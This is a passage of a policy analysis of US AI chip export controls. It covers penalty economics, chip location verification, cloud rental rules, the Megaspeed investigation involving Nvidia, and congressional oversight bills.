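*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies with digital documents. These measures would make fake labels and paperwork harder to use, but they would not stop an approved buyer from moving the servers after they arrived.

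### Whether breaking the rules pays

The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. Suppose a chipmaker with a 70 per cent profit margin sells $100 million of chips illegally. It makes $70 million, and the most BIS can fine it is $200 million. If *p* is the chance that it has to pay the maximum, the sale is profitable on average when:

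$200 million × *p* < $70 million

So the company can expect to profit from the sale unless the chance of the penalty is above 35 per cent. That threshold rises to 37.5 per cent at Nvidia's 75 per cent gross margin, and falls to 5 per cent for a server maker that keeps only 10 per cent of the price. The same penalty therefore deters server makers much more than chipmakers, even though the controls are aimed at chips.

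Epoch AI's middle guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, below the 35 per cent needed. The chance that the chipmaker is penalised is lower still, because detecting a smuggler does not show that the original seller did anything wrong.

BIS often fines companies less than the maximum. Under guidelines it revised in 2024, the starting point for the penalty is at most half the value of the transaction if the violation is less serious and the company reports it. BIS has a good reason to offer this discount, since it would never hear of many violations if companies did not report them. But on a $100 million sale the starting point would be at most $50 million, less than the $70 million profit, so a chipmaker could pay such a penalty every time and still make money.

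The calculation also leaves out several reasons to obey the law. People who wilfully break the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty their company can't take on for them. BIS can take away a company's right to export, which would cost Nvidia far more than any fine. That threat is less believable against Nvidia than against a small distributor, because much of the American AI industry depends on Nvidia's chips.

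If a shortage lets Nvidia sell every chip it makes to lawful buyers at the same price, an illegal sale earns it nothing extra. Middlemen then have a stronger incentive, because they profit from the difference between the legal price and the price in China. Epoch AI estimates that the chips resell for up to twice their original price. In one case it lists, a dealer reportedly sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million.

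The most important omission is that a company may break no law if it sells chips without knowing they will be diverted. A chipmaker that sells to an apparently honest server company keeps its profit even if the chips end up in Shanghai. If Nvidia's chips made up $1.5 billion of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, Nvidia would have earned about $1.1 billion in gross profit on them. Nobody has charged Nvidia with anything. The rule against deliberately avoiding facts is supposed to stop companies from profiting this way, but it is hard to prove why a company did not ask more questions.

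### What companies have paid

The largest export control penalties on American technology companies have involved products other than AI chips. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without a licence. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

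Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of twice the value of its sales, which is more than any company's profit on them would be. Seagate paid only 27 per cent of the value of its sales, but BIS said this was more than double its estimated profit, because disk drives have thin margins. An AI chipmaker with a 70 per cent margin would keep more than half its profit after paying 27 per cent of the value of its sales.

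Penalties can be much smaller. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, paid $500,000 in 2024 after voluntarily disclosing $17.1 million of unlicensed shipments to a Chinese company. Gerut (2026) noted that Supermicro has broken export rules before. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 over equipment that went to Iran and paid a $150,000 criminal fine.

The Commerce and Justice Departments say that export control penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with those under the Biden administration. A few large settlements could account for much of that increase, which covers goods of all kinds. Nvidia's position would change more if BIS fined a chipmaker for ignoring warning signs about a customer, because other chipmakers would know better how much checking the law requires.

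### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a seller or the government check where a chip is without sending an inspector. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered.
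4. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond between a server's request and a chip's reply allows for at most 150 kilometres between them. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, or about 38 through ordinary fibre-optic cable, where light is slower.

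A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Operators can reduce this problem by repeating the test and using several servers. The method works less well in Hanoi than in Malaysia, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, a distance that changes the reply time by only a millisecond or two.

This would have made the alleged tricks in the Supermicro case much harder. A dummy server cannot sign a message, and moving a sticker does not change the key inside a chip. Smugglers could switch the chips off or disconnect them from the internet, but the seller would then know from the missing replies which chips to look for. A skilled attacker might also copy a chip's secret key and have another machine answer from Malaysia, though that would be difficult with thousands of chips.

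Nvidia has objected to building compulsory controls into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that "kill switches" and secret ways into a chip would create weaknesses for hackers and damage trust in American technology. This is a strong argument against remote shutoff, but a weaker one against location checks, which only require the chip to answer a message. Still, the Chinese government's questions about the H20 suggest that foreign customers may not believe an American tracking feature does nothing else.

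Nvidia has since produced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate the company had "developed and deployed" to help detect and prevent smuggling. This undermines any claim that tracking is impractical. However, when Nvidia described its monitoring software in December 2025, it said that installation was optional, so a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory.

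If the checks become compulsory and only Nvidia sees the results, officials would depend on the company to report that its own customers' chips were missing. The government could avoid this by running the servers itself or by having an independent organisation run them.

### Renting chips abroad

None of these location checks would have found anything wrong with INF Tech's arrangement in Indonesia. The chips were where the seller said they would be, and the Chinese company used them over the internet.

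Such remote access was legal for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice made sense when most customers rented ordinary computers, but it also let Chinese developers rent AI chips they could not buy.

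Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million in total, including rented chips. But even the lower limit is about the same as Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, which does not count rented chips. Stopping all smuggling might therefore remove less than half of the foreign computing power that the controls were meant to deny China.

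The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. It requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies if the seller knows those companies will get more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 758 H100s. INF Tech rented chips totalling roughly 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit.

The rule also puts a duty on the data centre operator, the company that knows the customer, which the older rules mostly failed to do. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that later starts serving such customers above the limit needs a licence, even if it was not involved in the original export. Operators must also check whether Chinese companies indirectly own or control their customers.

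A Chinese developer could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of several operators. The rule adds together the chips in data centres that are connected to work as one, but separate companies' data centres may not count as connected. Splitting up the chips would make training a large model much harder, but it would be less of a problem for running a finished one, because each site can answer different users.

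There is also an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social media site. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less dangerous. But a company such as ByteDance recommends videos and also develops AI models, and it can use the same chips for both. The data centre's operator would have to know which of these its tenant was doing, and many cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run.

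Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Companies that followed the 2009 advice could reasonably object to being punished for it. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips, but much less so for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

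## Investigating a customer when the supplier has access: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, was one of the data centre operators that bought Nvidia's chips in bulk. From June 2024 to February 2026 it spent at least $4.8 billion on equipment that used Nvidia technology, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). American investigators suspected it of smuggling chips into China. Nvidia did not generally need a licence to sell to a Singaporean company at the time, so the legal questions were where the chips went next and who knew about it.

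Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No charges against it or Nvidia were public on 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

Megaspeed's purchases came to less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue over those months, so Nvidia could have dropped it without much damage to its profits. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the officials who were investigating Megaspeed.

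The table shows what kind of evidence supports each step. The Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice issued the official statement on 16 November 2026. Teter gave the sworn testimony in an interview with the leaders of two House committees on 2 December. The unnamed officials spoke mainly to The New York Times.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an inquiry | Official statement |
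| Late 2024 | American authorities ask Nvidia for records related to Megaspeed | Sworn testimony |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | American agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Official statement, but Teter testified that it was October |
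| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators | Unnamed officials; Teter testified that he contacted them, probably around this time |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore's account |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed officials |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead | Official statement, without a date |

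The two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. They credited the Commerce Department with spotting the suspicious activity through its own monitoring. But they did not mention Nvidia's contacts with the investigators, which the Times had reported a week earlier, or any pause in the work.

### Nvidia's contacts with the investigators

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They had discussed the Singaporean government's investigation into her. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on".

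Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. Soon after, he told Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler about the "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the investigation, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case.

The Times had described much the same contact from the agents' side. In August 2025 Teter wrote to the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) says the agents were alarmed that Nvidia had used their superior's name. They refused to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), a Commerce official told the Times that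 Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book.

Teter's testimony supports the anonymous officials' central claim that Kessler sent Nvidia's lawyer to the investigators. It does not show that Kessler meant to help Nvidia. He may have just directed a caller to the right office and then told his staff to follow the rules. But when agents hear from a company that their boss has approved its call, they cannot easily know whether he wants them to cooperate with the company. Some of the agents thought the contact broke procedure.

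YAC News reported that BIS later told the agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and separately ordered them not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the government. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction on contact or on what authority. The instruction may have been an attempt to prevent more awkward emails, but it also meant that Kessler, a political appointee, would know each time an agent needed something from Nvidia. YAC News noted that the order of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the instruction or that the instruction affected the case.

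A BIS spokesman said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. That may be true of some of his contacts, but by his own account he also wanted to find out about the investigation.

### Why the Justice Department took over

The Times's sources said the case moved quickly to the Justice Department to protect the case from any damage Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have caused. The official statement suggests a more ordinary reason, that the June inspection had turned the inquiry into a criminal matter. Both could be true, since only the Justice Department can prosecute a crime.

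Neither explanation suggests that the government dropped the case to please Nvidia. A company that wanted to stop an investigation would be unlikely to want it sent to criminal prosecutors. The change may still have delayed the investigation, because new investigators have to learn the case. More than a year later there were no public charges, though smuggling cases involving several countries are often slow.

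CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader accusation. Unnamed insiders said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded several investigations, and that agents had turned to the FBI. One source said "cases died inside Commerce". If that is right, the Megaspeed case was unusual mainly because it was not stopped. The government has charged 17 people with chip smuggling, so many cases did go ahead, but that figure does not show how many others the department stopped.

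### When a supplier should talk to investigators

Investigators usually need the supplier's help. Nvidia can tell them which chips it shipped, to which server maker and when, and it can send its own staff to look for the chips. A company that receives a request for records may reasonably ask, for example, which years the request covers or whether it should keep supplying the customer. Agents sometimes want the supplier to keep selling, because a sudden refusal would warn the suspect.

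The risk to the case comes largely from what agents tell Nvidia, because it shows how much the government knows. The sales records Nvidia gives the agents help them. Suppose Nvidia learned that agents were interested in one warehouse in Malaysia, and someone at the company mentioned this to the customer. The customer could empty the warehouse, or fill it with dummy servers like the ones prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

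Teter had spoken to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer shortly before he called Kessler. There is no public evidence that he later told them anything about the American investigation, and the agents appear to have given him no information he could pass on. The agents were right to refuse the meeting, because they could not know who had asked him to call.

A supplier can also become a suspect. If Nvidia had sold chips knowing that Megaspeed would send them to China, it would have broken the law itself, so the agents had to find out what Nvidia's staff knew. A private conversation between Nvidia and the agents' boss makes that harder to do fairly. If prosecutors ever charge Megaspeed, its lawyers could also cite that conversation to argue that Nvidia used its access to direct blame towards its customer.

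### Nvidia's count of the chips

Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even at $20,000 each, the uncounted chips would have been worth $1 billion. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy.

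The low count may not have been deliberate, since Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and may not have had complete figures. It is still a clear example of information dependence, because officials who relied on Nvidia's total would have looked for far too few chips. They could have discovered the error only by asking the server makers or checking trade records.

Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The two departments and an Nvidia spokesman say June 2025. Teter testified that he was "certain" of October and unsure about anything earlier, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which examined all 183 pages of his interview. He recalled ordering the block after Nvidia's staff visited a site in Malaysia and were told they could not open the crates. Nvidia may have imposed a partial block in June and a complete one in October, but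 nobody has said so publicly.

In November 2025, after both dates, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records. They were worth about $787 million. The chips could have left Nvidia before the block and reached Megaspeed later through a server maker. The spokesman said Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but that permission would not normally cover so many new chips.

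Teter's testimony suggests another way chips might get past a block. Nvidia sells through partners such as server makers, and he indicated that it may not have told them about its later decision to block companies in Alice Huang's network. If Nvidia didn't tell them about the Megaspeed block either, they could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders.

Nvidia's public statements from the time add to the confusion. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It also said it had asked the American government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. But if Teter's date is right, he had blocked Megaspeed a month earlier because it would not let Nvidia look inside some crates. Perhaps Nvidia's staff opened the crates in the meantime. In December Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but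 it did not tell Bloomberg how many chips it found.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have considered it a sign of smuggling if Nvidia could not confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips. Fifty chips would be worth about $2.2 million at the price of the November imports. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, a discrepancy of that size could be a clerical error, but it would be alarming if every inspection found another 50 unaccounted for.

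### Singapore's request for help

Singapore was running its own investigation. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Three months earlier, its police had helped American agents inspect Megaspeed.

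American prosecutors may have had a good reason not to share evidence with Singapore. Evidence they give to another government can reach the suspect through that country's courts, and intelligence agencies often refuse to let anyone share what they have collected. But if agents were also under orders not to name Megaspeed outside the government, they would have struggled to help Singapore even when sharing was harmless. Nobody has established whether the order had that effect.

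Singapore's investigation ended without charges against Alice Huang. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs did not find enough evidence of offences involving possibly inaccurate declarations and gave her a stern warning, Sharpe Research reported. The ministry said it had not investigated her for spying. This outcome does not prove that Megaspeed kept its chips out of China, because Singapore was investigating declarations and may have lacked evidence that the US government had.

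The United States cannot enforce its chip controls in Southeast Asia without local police. Singapore will have less reason to send officers on the next inspection if it gets little in return.

### Jensen Huang's relationship and the reported warnings

Jensen Huang told senators that he and Alice Huang were involved from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. That period includes the request for Nvidia's records, the inspection and both possible dates of the block. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

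He did not report the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This was a business problem because anyone in his position would find it hard to judge fairly whether Nvidia should stop supplying Megaspeed or how thoroughly it should search the warehouses. If the board had known, it could have given those decisions to somebody else. Committee members asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, and he answered that one "must consider the possibility".

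American officials have reportedly concluded that she worked for China's intelligence service. Beijing denies it, and no charges against her have been made public. Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had never given her sensitive information. Mollman reported that Huang also said the government had never warned him about her.

Unnamed sources say the government did warn the president. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the reports, officials told Trump about the relationship in October 2025. Before Trump's trip to China in May 2026, a classified memo to senior officials warned that Huang was close to a Chinese spy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly learned that Huang was joining the trip while their plane was refuelling in Alaska, and told Trump about the intelligence there. Asked in November whether he knew at the time, Trump said,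 "No, I didn't hear about it then."

The October date matters most for chip policy, because Trump announced the H200 decision two months later. If the report is right, Trump approved the sale, which Huang had lobbied for, after officials told him that Huang might be exposed to Chinese intelligence. He could still have thought the sale was a good idea, but he would have had a strong reason to get the facts about Huawei and the Chinese market from someone other than Huang. The memo is not public and the sources are anonymous, so this account is not certain.

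### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Huang on 8 November 2026, after he admitted the relationship. The next day, Trump said the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving him, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed this. Huang resigned on 11 November, and the board brought him back less than two weeks later.

The government was closely involved in Huang's return, beyond Trump's calls to him and Vice President JD Vance's offer to help with the board. Trump has acknowledged that he supported the reinstatement partly because the stock market was falling. NPR reported that month that the board cited government input when it said Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

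There is a reasonable case for asking the government, since the board could not see classified intelligence about its chief executive and only officials could tell it whether they objected. But the Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation of Nvidia's customer. When a president publicly supports one of the main witnesses, prosecutors may hesitate to follow evidence against that witness, even if nobody asks them to hold back. It would have been safer for security officials to write to the board after finishing their work, without encouragement from the White House.

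Sharpe Research found that neither the hearings nor Teter's testimony shows that Huang promised anything in exchange for his return. Teter is a limited source on this because he said he stayed out of the process. He told the committees that he had "personal feelings" about the reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

### Huang's testimony and his lawyer's

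At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer". He testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, but was still investigating. Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public about smuggling. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China."

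His belief may be sincere, but Nvidia's lack of proof is weak support for it. Huang told the same hearing that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look at all the boxes. Boxes that Nvidia can't open are not evidence that the chips are still there.

Huang's answers also differed from the ones Teter gave the House committees. The table is based on Sharpe Research's reading of the testimony and on Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

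| Subject | Huang | Teter |
|---|---|---|
| When Huang learned of the Megaspeed block | On 1 December: "quite a bit later". On 3 December: Teter told him, but he could not recall when | He told Huang "right away", and Huang "accepted it" |
| When Huang learned the reason | Between his two appearances in December 2026 | He called the reason "pretty clear" but did not say outright that he had told Huang |
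| Who was responsible for export compliance | At first: "It would be Tim Teter". Later he also named the finance chief and operations teams | "A team and companywide effort" that he oversaw but did not head |

These differences do not prove that either man lied. If Teter's October date is right, the conversation about the block was more than a year before they testified. Teter also said that Huang sometimes did not know things Teter had assumed he knew, and Teter twice cited lawyer-client confidentiality to avoid describing their discussions. It would still be surprising if Huang forgot when he learned that his company had blocked a firm whose former chief executive he was seeing, or if he never asked why. An email or note from October 2025 could settle the matter better than more questions.

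Their answers about compliance are less dramatic but may matter more. Teter agreed with a lawmaker that no single person had been in charge of it. At a company that sells hundreds of billions of dollars of controlled technology, someone should have had the authority to stop a sale and the duty to explain the decision. Huang says Nvidia has since created posts for compliance and national security. The company also told the financial regulator in December that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", though this concerned its financial reporting.

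The Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, published the transcript of Teter's interview and said it raised "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic compliance systems (Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026)). Sharpe Research checked 32 claims lawmakers had made about the interview and found that the transcript confirmed 12 and partly or broadly supported another 14. Three were not in the transcript, three could not be checked, and none was flatly contradicted. The lawmakers' summaries are therefore useful, but their exact wording needs checking against the transcript.

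### Safeguards for the next case

The simplest improvement would be to record every contact between a company and the senior officials who oversee an investigation. Each entry should include the date, the people involved, what the company asked and what it learned, and the lead investigator should get a copy the same day. If BIS had kept such a record in 2025, Congress would not need to compare Kessler's reported remarks with Teter's memory. The record should stay confidential while the case is open, because publishing it could warn the suspect, but Commerce's inspector general should be able to read it at any time.

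A barrier between licensing and enforcement would be harder to build, because Kessler is in charge of both. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter proposed security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter showed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then explained the companies' position on a call with several American agencies. The buyers were helping to write the limits on themselves, though it is useful to ask buyers whether a condition is practical. Kessler was also relying on the lawyer who had approached him about Megaspeed a few months earlier.

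Officials would find it easier to resist pressure if those two relationships were separate. The head of enforcement could report on open cases directly to the secretary or the inspector general, and Commerce could bar anyone negotiating licences with a company from discussing investigations with it. Enforcement would still have to share information with licensing, since a licensing officer needs to know if a buyer is suspected of smuggling, but information should rarely need to go the other way. This separation would not have solved every problem at Commerce, where insiders accuse the secretary himself of impeding cases.

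The government has already partly used one remedy, a separate prosecutor, by moving the Megaspeed case from Kessler to the Justice Department. A standing rule could make such a transfer automatic whenever a company under investigation, or its supplier, contacts a political appointee about a case. The rule should let Commerce's agents keep working under the prosecutors, so that a company could not slow an investigation just by calling an appointee.

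Even the Justice Department is not completely separate. Its joint statement with Commerce praised Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick while Commerce's handling of the case was in dispute. Attorney General Todd Blanche has since denied that the Justice Department is investigating Lutnick over the chip controls, EconoTimes reported. If the evidence pointed towards senior officials, Blanche could appoint a special counsel, an outside prosecutor with more independence. But he would choose the counsel, and he answers to a president who helped bring Huang back.

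## Oversight by Congress

Congress is independent of the president, and it wrote the law under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences. Lawmakers who distrust the agency can demand its records, publish them, make officials testify, withhold money, write a chip rule into law or give the licensing power to someone else. In 2025 and 2026 they used or threatened to use all of these powers.

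### Records and witnesses

Any member of Congress can ask an agency for records, but normally only a committee's majority can force it to hand them over. On 12 November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two tax committees, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, asked Lutnick to preserve all records on Nvidia's licences, the H200 tariff and the department's contacts with the company. Their letter says the tariff appears to be an unconstitutional export tax (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). As members of the minority they could not compel an answer, but Democrats will gain that power when they take control of both chambers in January 2027. The letter makes it harder for the department to discard records before then.

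Publishing licence records is a stronger step. The Export Control Reform Act keeps them confidential to protect business secrets, but a committee can release them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release records on 19 November, Inquisitr reported. The committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

The release let outsiders see for the first time which Chinese companies BIS had approved. It came six months after the last approvals in the records, too late for anyone to object beforehand. Applicants may write less candidly about their customers if they expect competitors and the Chinese government to read their applications. A committee could reduce that risk by regularly publishing buyers and quantities but not prices or technical plans.

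Records rarely explain why an official made a decision, so committees also call witnesses. Lutnick's spokesperson said in mid-November that he would testify voluntarily, and the Senate Banking Committee had asked him to appear on 10 December. On 1 December the Republican senator John Kennedy said Lutnick had backed out, according to *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (Hanson, 2026). The next day, after the White House became involved, Lutnick agreed to appear on 17 December.

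Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, report that on 3 December the committee authorised its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick without another vote if he does not appear as promised. Another Republican, Thom Tillis, proposed the motion, and nobody audibly opposed it. Senators are likely to ask why Commerce took until November 2026 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its main export blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that his department and others agreed on the listing but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick has denied impeding smuggling investigations.

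A subpoena is hard to enforce against a cabinet secretary. The Senate can refer a refusal for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case, and it has often declined when an official was following the president's instructions. Court cases are slow. Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, received a House subpoena in April 2019 and did not testify until June 2021. Lutnick probably has less to fear from the courts than from the embarrassment of defying senators from his own party. Company directors have less protection because they cannot claim executive privilege. Scott and Elizabeth Warren have both said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board.

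### Funding and removal

Congress also controls Commerce's budget. Chris Van Hollen is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds the department. When an interviewer asked if he was prepared to withhold money over the Nvidia affair, he answered "Absolutely," Mollman reported in *Chris Van Hollen Threatens Commerce Department Funding Over Nvidia Scandal*.

To improve enforcement, Congress could withhold money for the secretary's office until he hands over records, and give BIS money that it may spend only on inspections. A general budget cut would be a poor way to do this, since it could leave BIS with fewer inspectors and engineers and more dependent on companies for facts.

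Some lawmakers want to take export controls away from Lutnick or remove him from office, according to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). A White House official replied that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary". Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, has called for Lutnick's impeachment. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but removal requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate* (Caputo and Kight, 2026) describes a growing desire among Republican senators to help Democrats oust him, though this is still far from two-thirds of the Senate voting to do so.

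Removing Lutnick would give senators some influence over later chip policy, because they could ask the next nominee for commitments on chip licensing before voting to confirm. It would not reverse the H20 or H200 decisions, which Trump made himself.

### The chip bills

Lawmakers can also write the rule themselves. They usually do so through the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the latest bill on 8 December 2026. The House could vote on it the same week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

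| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Negotiators left it out of the 2025 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diversion | In the 2026 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review chip sales, and ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months | In the 2026 defence bill |
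| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to chips used through the cloud | The House passed it in January 2026; the defence bill has its own remote access provision |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | In the 2026 defence bill, in a softer form |

The GAIN AI Act would have required a company that wanted to send advanced chips to China to certify that American customers had been given the first chance to buy them. It would also have blocked the shipment if the company had a backlog of American orders or offered foreign buyers better terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did Anthropic. All three would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for scarce chips. Nvidia, which would have lost some freedom to choose its customers, said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

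The Chip Security Act would require sellers to know where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if they learn of diversion or tampering. One version allowed several methods of checking location, from inspections to signals sent by the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking Congress to keep the Senate's version out of the defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm. The article also describes Anthropic as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying.

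Chipmakers would have to pay for the checks and might lose customers who dislike tracking. AI developers would lose little directly, but those that buy chips for data centres abroad would have more paperwork. Anthropic would gain if less smuggling left its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. Nvidia might also gain if the government accepted Nvidia's tracking software and smaller chipmakers had to develop theirs from scratch.

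The AI OVERWATCH Act is modeled on the law on arms sales. In the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, the government would notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. It passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, but Trump vetoed them. The advance notice might be more useful than the vote, since lawmakers could question a buyer before any chips shipped.

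The ban on Blackwell chips would apply without a vote on each sale. It would cost Nvidia no current licensed revenue from China, because the administration already disallows Blackwell sales there and the H200 belongs to the previous generation. But Trump could no longer offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal, and Nvidia could no longer persuade him to allow sales that could be worth billions of dollars to the company. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions.

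The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22. It would give Commerce clear authority over the use of chips through the cloud. The November 2026 rule reached that use indirectly, by restricting exports to the data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Clearer authority would help BIS defend the rule in court but would not stop a later administration from repealing it. The defence bill goes further and would oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access.

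This bill seems to have attracted less open lobbying from companies than the others. Cloud companies with Chinese customers could lose rental income, and Nvidia could lose the chip orders that those rentals pay for. American AI developers would gain because their Chinese competitors would have less computing power.

The MATCH Act would apply U.S. controls to allied countries' makers of chipmaking equipment if their governments did not restrict the equipment themselves. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, the Netherlands' main equipment maker. American equipment makers have more mixed interests, since they already face strict controls and would lose fewer sales to foreign competitors if those competitors were also restricted.

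### How negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act

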